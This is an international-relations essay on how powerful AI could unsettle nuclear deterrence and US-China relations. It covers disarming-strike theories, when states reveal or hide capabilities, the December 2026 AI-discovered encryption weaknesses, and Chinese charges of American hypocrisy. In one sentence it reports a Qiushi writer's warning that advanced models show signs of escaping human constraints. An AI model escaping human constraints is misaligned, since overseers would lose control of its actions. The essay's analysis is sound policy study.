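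AI can also help states hide their nuclear forces. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point says AI could insert false images into satellite feeds or guide underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. The essay predicts that the contest between hiding and finding these forces will speed up rather than end, and that any lead will be brief and hard to measure. This supports Fearon's view that an attacker would struggle to know whether it was ahead.

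### Which premises changed in 2026

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger claim than Fearon's, arguing that limits described by the theory of computation stand in the way of a disarming strike. Lin (2025) explains the reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. An attacker's computer has to work out what is happening from thousands of sensor readings that many different situations could have produced. More readings rule out some of these situations but also add to the work, and the computing required can grow faster than anyone can supply it, so the answer might arrive centuries too late.

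Lin points out that this argument applies only to the worst possible cases, and real battlefields may present easier ones. Lin adds that an approximate answer may be good enough and need far less computing. Winter-Levy also does not go as far as Geist.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about hard problems. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains that it concerned the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a given logical expression true. The hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case grew exponentially with the number of variables. Proofs that relied on it no longer show that other problems are hard.

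The refutation will not help anyone find submarines. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm does no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. Most claims of this kind rest on the more general assumption that P does not equal NP, which has been neither proved nor disproved. Still, the refutation is a reason to be wary of certainty that a superintelligent system could never solve a problem, when that certainty depends on an unproved assumption. Geist's other argument, that an enemy may have planted false data, is stronger. No amount of computing can show which readings to ignore if all the evidence about them is equally suspect.

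Recent AI progress bears most directly on the debate through cyberattack. In an interview recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy and Lalwani already thought this the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear force. Pimpale cites the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws, but he thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over an early-warning system outright. He thinks it more likely that an attacker could confuse the operators, delay them or make them doubt what they saw. Delay would help an attacker only if it could also find and destroy the weapons. The physical obstacles to finding and destroying them have changed less. The first American satellite in a constellation that might help to detect submarines will not launch until 2028.

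### An impossible strike can still cause a war

In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Like Patell and Guest, he thinks mistaken fear can be enough to cause an attack. Chinese leaders might try to stop an American project to make their missiles useless even if every American engineer knew the project would fail.

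Leaders could easily overestimate the threat that a rival's AI poses to their nuclear weapons, because they cannot inspect the rival's most secret systems. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. Public talk about AI can make this fear worse. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees with Fearon that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them. He thinks the military pursuit of AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore advise governments to be careful how they describe the race for AI and its possible "wonder weapon".

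Mueller thinks fear leads to an attack only if leaders want to use force and decide that the likely results are worth the risk. China might not want to stop the American effort. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy the results, or it might doubt that Washington could control a system that belonged to a private laboratory.

The leading state could also wrongly believe that a first strike would work. Fearon thinks a planned attack of this kind is unlikely, because leaders would rarely see enough to gain from the gamble. He worries more about a crisis already under way, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike and a small apparent advantage makes waiting feel more dangerous.

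### What a rival could do instead of attacking

If Fearon is right, a nuclear rival has little reason to attack American data centres. An attack would risk war now to prevent a loss of independence that the rival's own weapons could prevent later. The rival would also have less need to trust American promises of restraint, because the United States could not safely threaten the rival's survival, whatever American intentions were. In the bargaining model, the United States could not demand everything, because a war would still be enormously damaging for both sides.

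The rival would do better to spend its money on keeping its nuclear weapons safe. It could build more launchers and decoys, improve its submarines and protect its command systems. Lin notes that a defender usually knows its own forces better than an attacker does and can test its countermeasures against them. Bomber crews responded to radar by flying low and jamming it, and missile designers responded to missile defences with multiple warheads and devices to confuse those defences.

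These precautions could themselves be dangerous. Trucks that drive faster to avoid detection will have more accidents. A government that fears losing its communications may let lower-ranking officers, or machines, launch weapons. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Many governments promise to keep humans in control, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that the nuclear powers have not agreed on a definition of human control or held sustained talks about it. A larger Chinese arsenal would also worsen the security dilemma, since American planners might respond with more interceptors and better ways of finding missiles.

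A secure arsenal would also not protect everything a rival cares about. Fearon expects that AI could help a state seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power, if that power cared less about the territory than the attacker did. Countries without nuclear weapons would have no such protection of their own, so the leading state's intentions would matter much more to them. They might still be hard to rule. Weisiger notes that overwhelming military power did not let the United States impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan, and he doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would settle most disputes.

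If Pimpale is right, building more missiles would help only temporarily, because the leading state could defeat each new missile for less than the rival spent building it. The rival might then try to slow the American AI programme itself, which Pimpale thinks would work only if it acted before the lead grew too large. A government that cannot tell which of the two is right can begin by hardening its forces, which would help in either case. It would still have to watch whether the cost of defeating its weapons was falling faster than it could replace them.

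## What the leading state gains by revealing or hiding its capability

A rival can watch for threats to its nuclear weapons only if it can find out what the leading state can do. Spies and satellites supply some of that information, and the leading state decides how much to add. It can disclose that it has a capability, how the capability works, or how it intends to use it. For example, a navy might tell an enemy that it can track the enemy's submarines and promise to leave missile submarines alone, while keeping its sensors secret.

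A state that admits it has a capability may deter an attack or win concessions, but it also tells its rival what to defend against. It has less to gain from explaining how the capability works, because the rival could use the explanation to copy or block it. The main reason to give technical details is to prove the claim is not a bluff. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over its military parades more than once so foreign observers would overcount them.

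A state that wants concessions also has to announce some of its aims, because a rival cannot give in to a demand it has not heard. A state that wants to reassure its rival can announce that it will show restraint, but this proves little by itself because a lying state could just as easily say the same.

### When it pays to show a capability

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied "clandestine" military capabilities, which work only if they stay secret. A state that reveals one may lose it, because the adversary can take countermeasures. But if the state keeps it secret, the adversary doesn't know how strong the state is and has no reason to make concessions. Earlier writers mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities, but they had concentrated on crises and wars, when secrecy matters most. Green and Long think states can have more reason to reveal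 them during a long peacetime competition, when they are trying to influence rivals and allies and may never fight the war for which they are saving the secret. They conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate it, so that losing it would matter less, and if the adversary might be unable to counter it.

A simple example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose a secret capability would be worth 100 to its owner in a war, and the chance of war is 5%, so the secret has an expected value of 5. Revealing it would bring political gains worth 3. If the rival would then have a 90% chance of finding a counter, the owner's expected loss from revealing it is 4.5, so the owner should hide it. If the rival's chance is only 20%, the expected loss is 1 and the owner should reveal it. Revealing it to the more capable rival also makes sense if the owner has a substitute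 that would work half as well, because the expected loss then falls to 2.25. But if the chance of war rises to 50%, the expected loss is 10 even against the less capable rival, and the owner should hide the capability.

A state therefore gains more from hiding a capability when rivals could easily counter it and the state expects to fight, and more from revealing it when a counter is hard and the state would rather bargain. AI can produce both kinds of advantage. A secret flaw in a rival's software is worth hiding because the rival may be able to fix it within days of hearing about it. A large lead in AI chips is worth revealing because China cannot quickly make up its shortage, however much it knows about American data centres.

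Green and Long's historical case, American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War, lies between these extremes. In *Article Review 145*, a review of their article, Holmes (2020) recalls that early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to come fairly close to the American coast. As Western navies got better at finding submarines, the Soviet navy kept its own in "bastions" near home, where aircraft, missiles and surface ships could protect them. This was an effective counter, but it depended on longer-range missiles that the Soviet Union had taken years to develop.

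Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, adds that a state can reveal part of a capability and hide the rest. It could show that it can hit ships from a certain distance but conceal the technical data an enemy would need to stop the attack. He also points out that total secrecy has a military drawback, because forces that never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly.

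Governments have deliberately made this kind of partial disclosure. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how the United States released information about its stealth aircraft and early missile-defence tests. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes how a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a standoff, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

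Revealing a capability works only if rivals believe what they see. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet warships, which carried their missiles and antennae on deck, with American ones, which stored their missiles inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked weaker. Observers can see even less of an AI system's capability, since a data centre looks much the same whatever it is running.

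Some AI capabilities are easy to prove. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an essay on a cryptography blog, explains that if an attack breaks a cipher completely in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see that it works. A small improvement in an attack is harder to check. Even a computer-verified proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. A leading state would find it much harder to prove that it could disarm a nuclear rival, because it could not demonstrate this without starting a war.

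The leading state may not know exactly how capable its AI is, either. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that a model may fail at a task when it has little computing power to reason with but succeed with much more. A government could therefore report its test results honestly and still understate what its AI could do with more chips.

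### Attacking on suspicion

Secrecy can also provoke an attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, rather than from economic growth. In their model, if a rival can see these investments perfectly, the result is peace, because a state does not start a dangerous programme if it would be attacked before finishing it. If the rival might miss the investment, the state is tempted to build in secret and finish before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

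Suppose again that a rival thinks exploitation would be ten times as bad as a fight, so it attacks if it puts the chance of exploitation above 10%. It first puts the chance that the leading state has a secret programme that would lead to exploitation at 30%. Its spies look for the programme and find nothing. If they would have found a real one 80% of the time, the chance that it exists falls to about 8%, and the rival waits. If they would have found it only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%, and the rival attacks. More than four times out of five, it would be attacking a state that had no such programme. In this example, the leading state would be safer if the rival's spies were better at finding secret programmes.

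Together, the two theories suggest that the leading state has an incentive to hide its capability while a rival can still copy or attack the work, and to reveal it once its advantage is complete and the rival can no longer counter it. The rival can work this out too, so it may take silence as a sign that the leading state is trying to gain a complete advantage.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness prevents war only because the rival can credibly threaten to stop the programme. If an attack on data centres would only delay the programme, the leading state might continue it openly. American companies already do something similar for commercial reasons. Delaney also warns that openness could backfire if a rival learns that the leading state is further ahead than the rival had thought.

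Uncertainty can sometimes help keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and has them estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models where states foresee the shift. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's result because the two models deal with different kinds of ignorance. A government that does not know where technology is heading may reasonably wait to find out, but it has less reason to wait if it thinks the other side already knows and is hiding the answer.

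The leading state may also have good reasons to hide some details. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists concealing AI facilities as one way to make an attack less likely to succeed. A state could admit that it has a programme and publish its test results without revealing where every important computer is. Its rival would then know that the programme existed but would find it harder to attack successfully.

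### The uncertain years before powerful AI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also regards uncertainty as more dangerous than the technology itself. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger is the long period before powerful AI arrives, when governments cannot tell how close anyone is to it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Governments could at least count missiles, but progress in AI is in data, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders find much harder to assess.

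Kreps therefore thinks a fast race could be safer than a slow one, provided governments can follow it. She suggests publishing test results, the amount of computing power in use, and enough information about new models for other governments to track progress. She does not ask anyone to publish the models themselves. Hardware audits and measurements of electricity use could help confirm these disclosures. She also expects powerful AI to help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

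She acknowledges that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides might be safer if both were open, but a state that disclosed its progress while its rival kept quiet could put itself at a disadvantage. She suggests that China might keep its progress secret, hoping to gain a temporary edge. She proposes disclosing progress in small steps that the other side can verify.

Moving faster would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, which weakens Kreps's argument. In the earlier bargaining example, a fall in the rival's chances from 0.5 to 0.05 did not lead to war when it was spread over nine years, but did when it happened in one. A rival that could see such a fall coming would have more reason to attack than one that was merely unsure. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, objects that racing also makes companies careless.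 He notes that by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back new models for many months. Openness would help with the danger Kreps describes, but the case for going faster is much weaker.

Kreps assumed that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away, but governments are already dealing with the kind of ambiguity she describes, as the December 2026 announcements about encryption showed.

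### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing the affected algorithms. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

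The companies had told the US government first and had consulted it about "what to disclose and when". The public had learned of the discoveries three days earlier, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies say this newer cryptography does not have the same weaknesses. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the NSA, in its notice, called the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said jointly that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

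The two statements caused confusion. A 2026 report on the Chinese news site ifeng, *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移*, repeated both and added that Reuters could not establish how they fitted together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' announcement on 5 December as part of an attempt, coordinated with the government, to calm people down.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but would not name the algorithms. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment and said the danger was not imminent,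 according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). By confirming the discovery, Britain could make the American claim more believable without revealing how the attacks worked, although Beijing might give little weight to the word of such a close American ally.

The United States and the companies disclosed that a capability existed but withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. President Truman had been similarly vague when he told Stalin about a new weapon in 1945. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, had been much more open. It described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. If a company publishes its harmless findings and withholds the dangerous ones,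 a rival can learn something even when the company publishes nothing.

Green and Long's conditions imply that the United States should have hidden the discovery altogether, because a rival that learned of it could change its encryption. But Americans rely on vulnerable encryption too, and the government could not warn every American bank and power company without also warning Beijing. The secret might not have lasted long, since two laboratories had found weaknesses separately. A state would have less reason to disclose an advantage that did not expose its own people, such as a better way to find submarines. The December announcements are therefore weak evidence that the United States would reveal a military breakthrough.

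Chinese officials could still learn a good deal from them. Most obviously, they could learn that American companies have unreleased models with capabilities outsiders cannot test. Comparisons of public models may therefore understate the American lead. Delaney expects this problem to grow as companies keep their best models internal for longer. Even released models can have restricted abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model widely but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

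The companies also knew about the weaknesses before the government did. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government decides to invest in a new source of power, and its rival tries to detect the decision. Here, two private laboratories testing their products found a capability of interest to every intelligence service. A rival watching only the Pentagon's budget and orders could have missed it, and the US government could not have disclosed it until the companies reported it.

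Chinese researchers also have some of these abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report in which researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. These weaknesses were different from the American discoveries, but finding them makes it less likely that American laboratories could keep such discoveries to themselves for long.

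Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the NSA's warning factually in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026). Chinese officials had shown more alarm about American models earlier in the year. In August, Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported private fears in China about a powerful model that it could not access. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. The models' capability worried him even though, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

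The American announcements did little to reassure Chen about US intentions. The companies promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they made no promise about what the US government would do with the weaknesses it already knew about. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the companies should act in the interest of "the American people and the world", and spoke of ensuring American leadership.

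The missing dates matter for the same reason. China cannot tell from the phrase "in recent months" how long American agencies may have been able to exploit the weaknesses. As ifeng reported, the NSA warned that hostile actors were collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A Chinese official would have to assume that the United States could do the same, although the announcements contain no evidence that it has. Changing its encryption can protect China's future messages, but not any that the United States has already recorded.

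## Why a rival may see the leader's assurances as hypocrisy

Here, a state is hypocritical if it proclaims a rule or a benevolent purpose and then exempts itself, for example by condemning others for storing intercepted messages while storing them itself. In 2026 Chinese officials, journalists and scholars often described the United States this way, usually over chips and AI models. Thinking a leading state hypocritical is different from fearing it, since a government can do either without the other.

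### Fear without distrust, and distrust without fear

Even if China's leaders were convinced that the American president sincerely wanted to share the benefits of powerful AI, they might resist because of the commitment problem. A later president would inherit the advantage and might not have the same aims.

Governments can distrust the United States without resisting it. Many think it applies its principles on human rights or trade selectively, yet they keep buying its weapons and signing its agreements because the double standard does them little harm. China might likewise regard American talk about AI safety as a pretext but see no need to resist if it expected the American lead to stay small or trusted its own nuclear weapons to protect it.

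Hypocrisy therefore affects the risk of war mainly by changing the rival's estimate of how the leading state would use its advantage. The rival in Patell and Guest's game waits only if it puts the chance of exploitation at 10% or less. Suppose it starts at 8% and then sees the leading state exempt itself from a rule. If an aggressive state would do this 90% of the time and a restrained one 60% of the time, the estimate rises to about 11.5%, and the rival fights. If a restrained state would do it 85% of the time, the estimate rises only to about 8.4%, and the rival keeps waiting. The smaller rise is probably more realistic, because powerful states often exempt themselves from rules for ordinary reasons, such as protecting an industry.

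The political scientist Sebastian Rosato, a realist who explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power, would give hypocrisy even less weight. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), he argued that states cannot be confident of each other's intentions. Those intentions are known only to a few leaders, who have good reasons to hide them and may later change their minds. Outsiders have to guess from speeches, institutions and military preparations, most of which would fit either a peaceful or an aggressive plan. If he is right, an American government that obeyed all its own rules would leave China almost as unsure as a hypocritical one. But a government can choose to wait without certainty if it thinks the danger is low enough, and even inconclusive evidence might keep its estimate that low.

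### Slowing down while staying ahead

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed. As Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He called this the period when AI would matter most geopolitically.

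The two requests can fit together. A country with a long lead can slow down for safety without being overtaken, and Amodei wanted American companies, including his own, to slow down too. He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. But his plan would slow China by keeping it short of chips, while American companies would slow down by choice and could speed up again at any time. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power.

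President Trump did not want any slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), he also described a "sick" conspiracy against AI and data centres that only China welcomed. That same week, Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown a plot against China.

Chinese writers also accuse the United States of a double standard over distillation. American officials say that Chinese companies have used it to steal American technology. In *携手反对人工智能霸权行径*, published in the Communist Party's theoretical journal Qiushi, Li Yan (2026) replied that American companies distil models themselves and sell distillation as a service. Li added that Anthropic had paid at least $1.5 billion to settle a case about some seven million pirated books, and cited Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures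 of worldwide spying by the National Security Agency, which came while Washington was complaining about Chinese hackers.

These examples vary in strength. The American complaint about distillation is that it copies a competitor's model without permission, so a company that distils its own model is not breaking the rule it wants others to follow. The pirated books are a better example, because that complaint was also about a company taking other people's work without permission. The Snowden case fits the definition best, although American officials have long tried to distinguish spying for national security from stealing commercial secrets for companies.

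### Each side's innocence seems obvious to itself

A rival may see the leader's assurances as hypocrisy even if no one is lying. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume the other side knows it too. If the other side then arms itself, they cannot see what it has to fear, so they conclude that it must be planning aggression. One of his examples was John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who said that the Soviet leader Khrushchev knew perfectly well that the United States was no threat to him.

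An American official who supports export controls may see them purely as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from a hostile army. To a Chinese official, they look like an attempt to hold back China's economy, and talk of shared benefits then sounds false. Chinese companies respond by building their own chips, which the American official may take as proof that China wants to dominate. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Paraná (2026) describes this cycle as a "technological security dilemma" that can arise without either side wanting it. Paraná adds that calling AI development a race makes the cycle worse, because each side comes to believe that if it holds back, the other will get ahead.

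Jervis also noticed that governments tend to see other countries' behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published on 16 September 2026 in China's state-run Global Times, is an example. It reported Chinese experts' view that the American executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused were both trying to contain China. In fact, the two groups disagreed openly. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its edge over China, whereas Amodei thought American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. But the experts were right that both men wanted the United States to keep its lead.

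Jervis thought some conflicts arise because a state really is aggressive, not because of a misunderstanding, and that trying to reassure such a state can be disastrous. His theory explains how two harmless governments could each come to see the other as a hypocrite, but it cannot show that the United States and China are harmless.

### What officials, journalists and scholars said in China

President Xi Jinping set out China's official position at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. He said that no single nation should dominate AI, as Ng and Chan reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. He also opposed "placing one's own security above that of other countries", in the English wording printed by the Morning Star. A month earlier, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to Global Times' *AI should not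 be owned by major countries* (2026).

On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, was asked about the claim in Amodei's essay that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. He seems to have objected to the description of China as a threat more than to the idea that AI is dangerous. In Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he objected to "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which an English reader could easily take as a dismissal of worries about AI itself. The Chinese phrase that Guancha printed is closer to "spreading threat narratives". The next day Guo said that governments needed to keep improving their safeguards against loss of control, and pointed out that China had just published a new version of its AI safety framework.

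The commerce ministry was blunter. After American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, it said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", Castillo and Chan reported. In a statement that Li Yan cites, its spokesman accused the Americans of double standards and called their conduct a typical case of AI hegemony.

In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in Qiushi in November, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that "certain countries" had turned AI into a security issue and a political tool, repeatedly imposed export controls, and bypassed the United Nations to form exclusive clubs. Qing did not name the United States, but most readers would have assumed it was meant. According to Qing, this behaviour has reduced trust between the great powers and so made it harder for them to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. Articles in Qiushi have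 the party's approval but are not government statements.

Qing also warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might one day threaten human survival. A party journal would hardly print this if the leadership thought AI safety was only an American excuse. Qing advised building trust through less sensitive work, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, before attempting a full agreement. A commentary on the journal's website earlier that month, 求是网's *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026), focused more on poor countries, accusing unnamed states of trying to monopolise advanced chips, data and computing power, which makes it more expensive for developing countries to train models.

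State newspapers used the strongest language. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times also described his approach as a silent Cold War that was "hypocritical and short-sighted". The News International's *China state media slams Anthropic’s AI slowdown call as ‘Cold War’ strategy* (2026) attributed those words to "China" in a line under its headline, although they came from a newspaper's opinion page. The Global Times also argued that shutting China out of AI research would increase the risk of losing control of the technology, according to the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026).

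The experts in Qi's article on containment were not officials either. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, predicted that no American company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said, which closely matches the definition of hypocrisy used here. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, accused Americans of assuming that other countries would treat America as America would treat them. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) on 24 September, the day Trump welcomed Xi to the White House.

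Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). The remark spread widely, and the headline presented it as a warning from China, but Gao does not speak for the government. He accused the United States of using AI for evil purposes, but he opposed dominance by any country, so an honest and generous leading state would presumably face the same opposition.

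Some people working on AI in China distrust American companies more than the American state. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and available to everyone. The post spread quickly online, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translated it. Liu feared a future in which a few companies controlled most resources. He expected AI to match his programming skill within a year, but kept developing AI because he thought other companies would go ahead even if he stopped.

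### Why a dominant state should care

Writing about the United States after the Cold War, Martha Finnemore explained in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2009) why accusations of hypocrisy can hurt even a state with no equal. Such a state can force others to comply, but it gets far more done, with less effort, if they accept its leadership as legitimate. To win that acceptance, it usually promotes general rules and ideals, some of which it eventually finds inconvenient. If it breaks them often and openly, other states become less willing to follow it.

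Finnemore did not think all hypocrisy was harmful, because a government that sometimes sacrifices an ideal to an urgent need may still do more for the ideal than one that never professed it. In *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013), she and Henry Farrell argued that Snowden's leaks were so damaging because they made it hard for other countries to keep overlooking the gap between what the United States said and what it did. Li Yan was still using the leaks against the United States thirteen years later.

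The United States needs this kind of cooperation for its AI policy. Its export controls work partly because the Netherlands and Japan also restrict sales of chipmaking machines. If other countries saw American safety rules as protection for American companies, they would have less reason to enforce them. They also have an alternative in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026).

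Finnemore's argument depends on the dominant state still needing other countries' help, and a state with a strategic monopoly might not. Hypocrisy would harm it most in the years before it gained that monopoly, while it was still asking its rivals to wait and its allies to trust it.

### American fears of a Chinese lead

American officials describe China in much the same way. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. Senator Jim Banks called the competition a moral race that the country must not lose. Two days earlier Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had said that the "biggest risk" from AI was China getting ahead. Quaggin (2026) reported all three remarks in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*.

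Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) described the fear behind such remarks, which was that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. Some people thought Western democracy might disappear too. American suspicion extends to private Chinese companies. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to "freeload" on American investment, an accusation that Li Yan considers a smear.

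Americans would object that China is autocratic, as Amodei calls it, while American presidents face elections, courts and a free press. These checks may well make the United States less likely to abuse an advantage. But they exist mainly to protect Americans, and a Chinese official could point out that they have not stopped the United States from attacking other countries.

American companies also stand to profit from fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America "must win the AI war". Chinese critics cite such advertisements when they say that American talk of danger is really about money, although Wang may have believed what he said.

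### Reasons to discount the charge

Many people in China do not talk about AI as a struggle for survival. In a September essay, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, the commentator Zhou Li (2026) described AI as primarily a tool for raising productivity, through uses such as factory quality control and automated customer service. Zhou noted that the United States treated AI as a matter of national security, but wrote more about electricity prices and cheap open models. Chinese policymakers and the public are both highly optimistic about the technology, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026).

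Some also doubt that anyone will gain a decisive advantage. According to Chen and Chen's *Chinese and US experts agree*, Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, thinks Silicon Valley has misled the American government into expecting one country to "squash" the others as one company squashes its competitors. He said in South China Morning Post's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025) that if one company did make a breakthrough, others would catch up within months. The Global Times article on containment also cited a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. A government that shared these doubts could resent American behaviour without being very afraid of it. Public confidence may hide worry, however, and Chinese officials had shown alarm about Mythos only weeks before.

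China also exempts itself from its own principles. Its leaders call for openness but have kept valuable technology at home. Marina Zhang (2026) describes how Chinese regulators used investment screening, data rules and controls on technology exports to intervene in a deal involving Manus, a company that makes AI agents. They decided that transferring parts of the software abroad required official approval. Gao suggested that China could use its control of rare earths to stop the United States from turning AI into military power, although Chinese officials condemn the use of chips in the same way. China also wants to lead the world in AI, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026). All this weakens the claim that China objects to double standards as such, though it doesn't make the criticism of the United States false.

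The charge could also be a bargaining tool. It is easy to make, appeals to developing countries, and pressures Washington to sell more chips. It also helps Chinese companies, which look generous beside American ones because they offer free and cheap models. The September attacks on Amodei came less than two weeks before Xi and Trump met. A commentary in China-US Focus openly described concern about Mythos as an opportunity for China to break Western technology monopolies. In 1946, the Soviet Union had similar reasons to call the American plan for controlling atomic energy unfair, whether or not it believed this.

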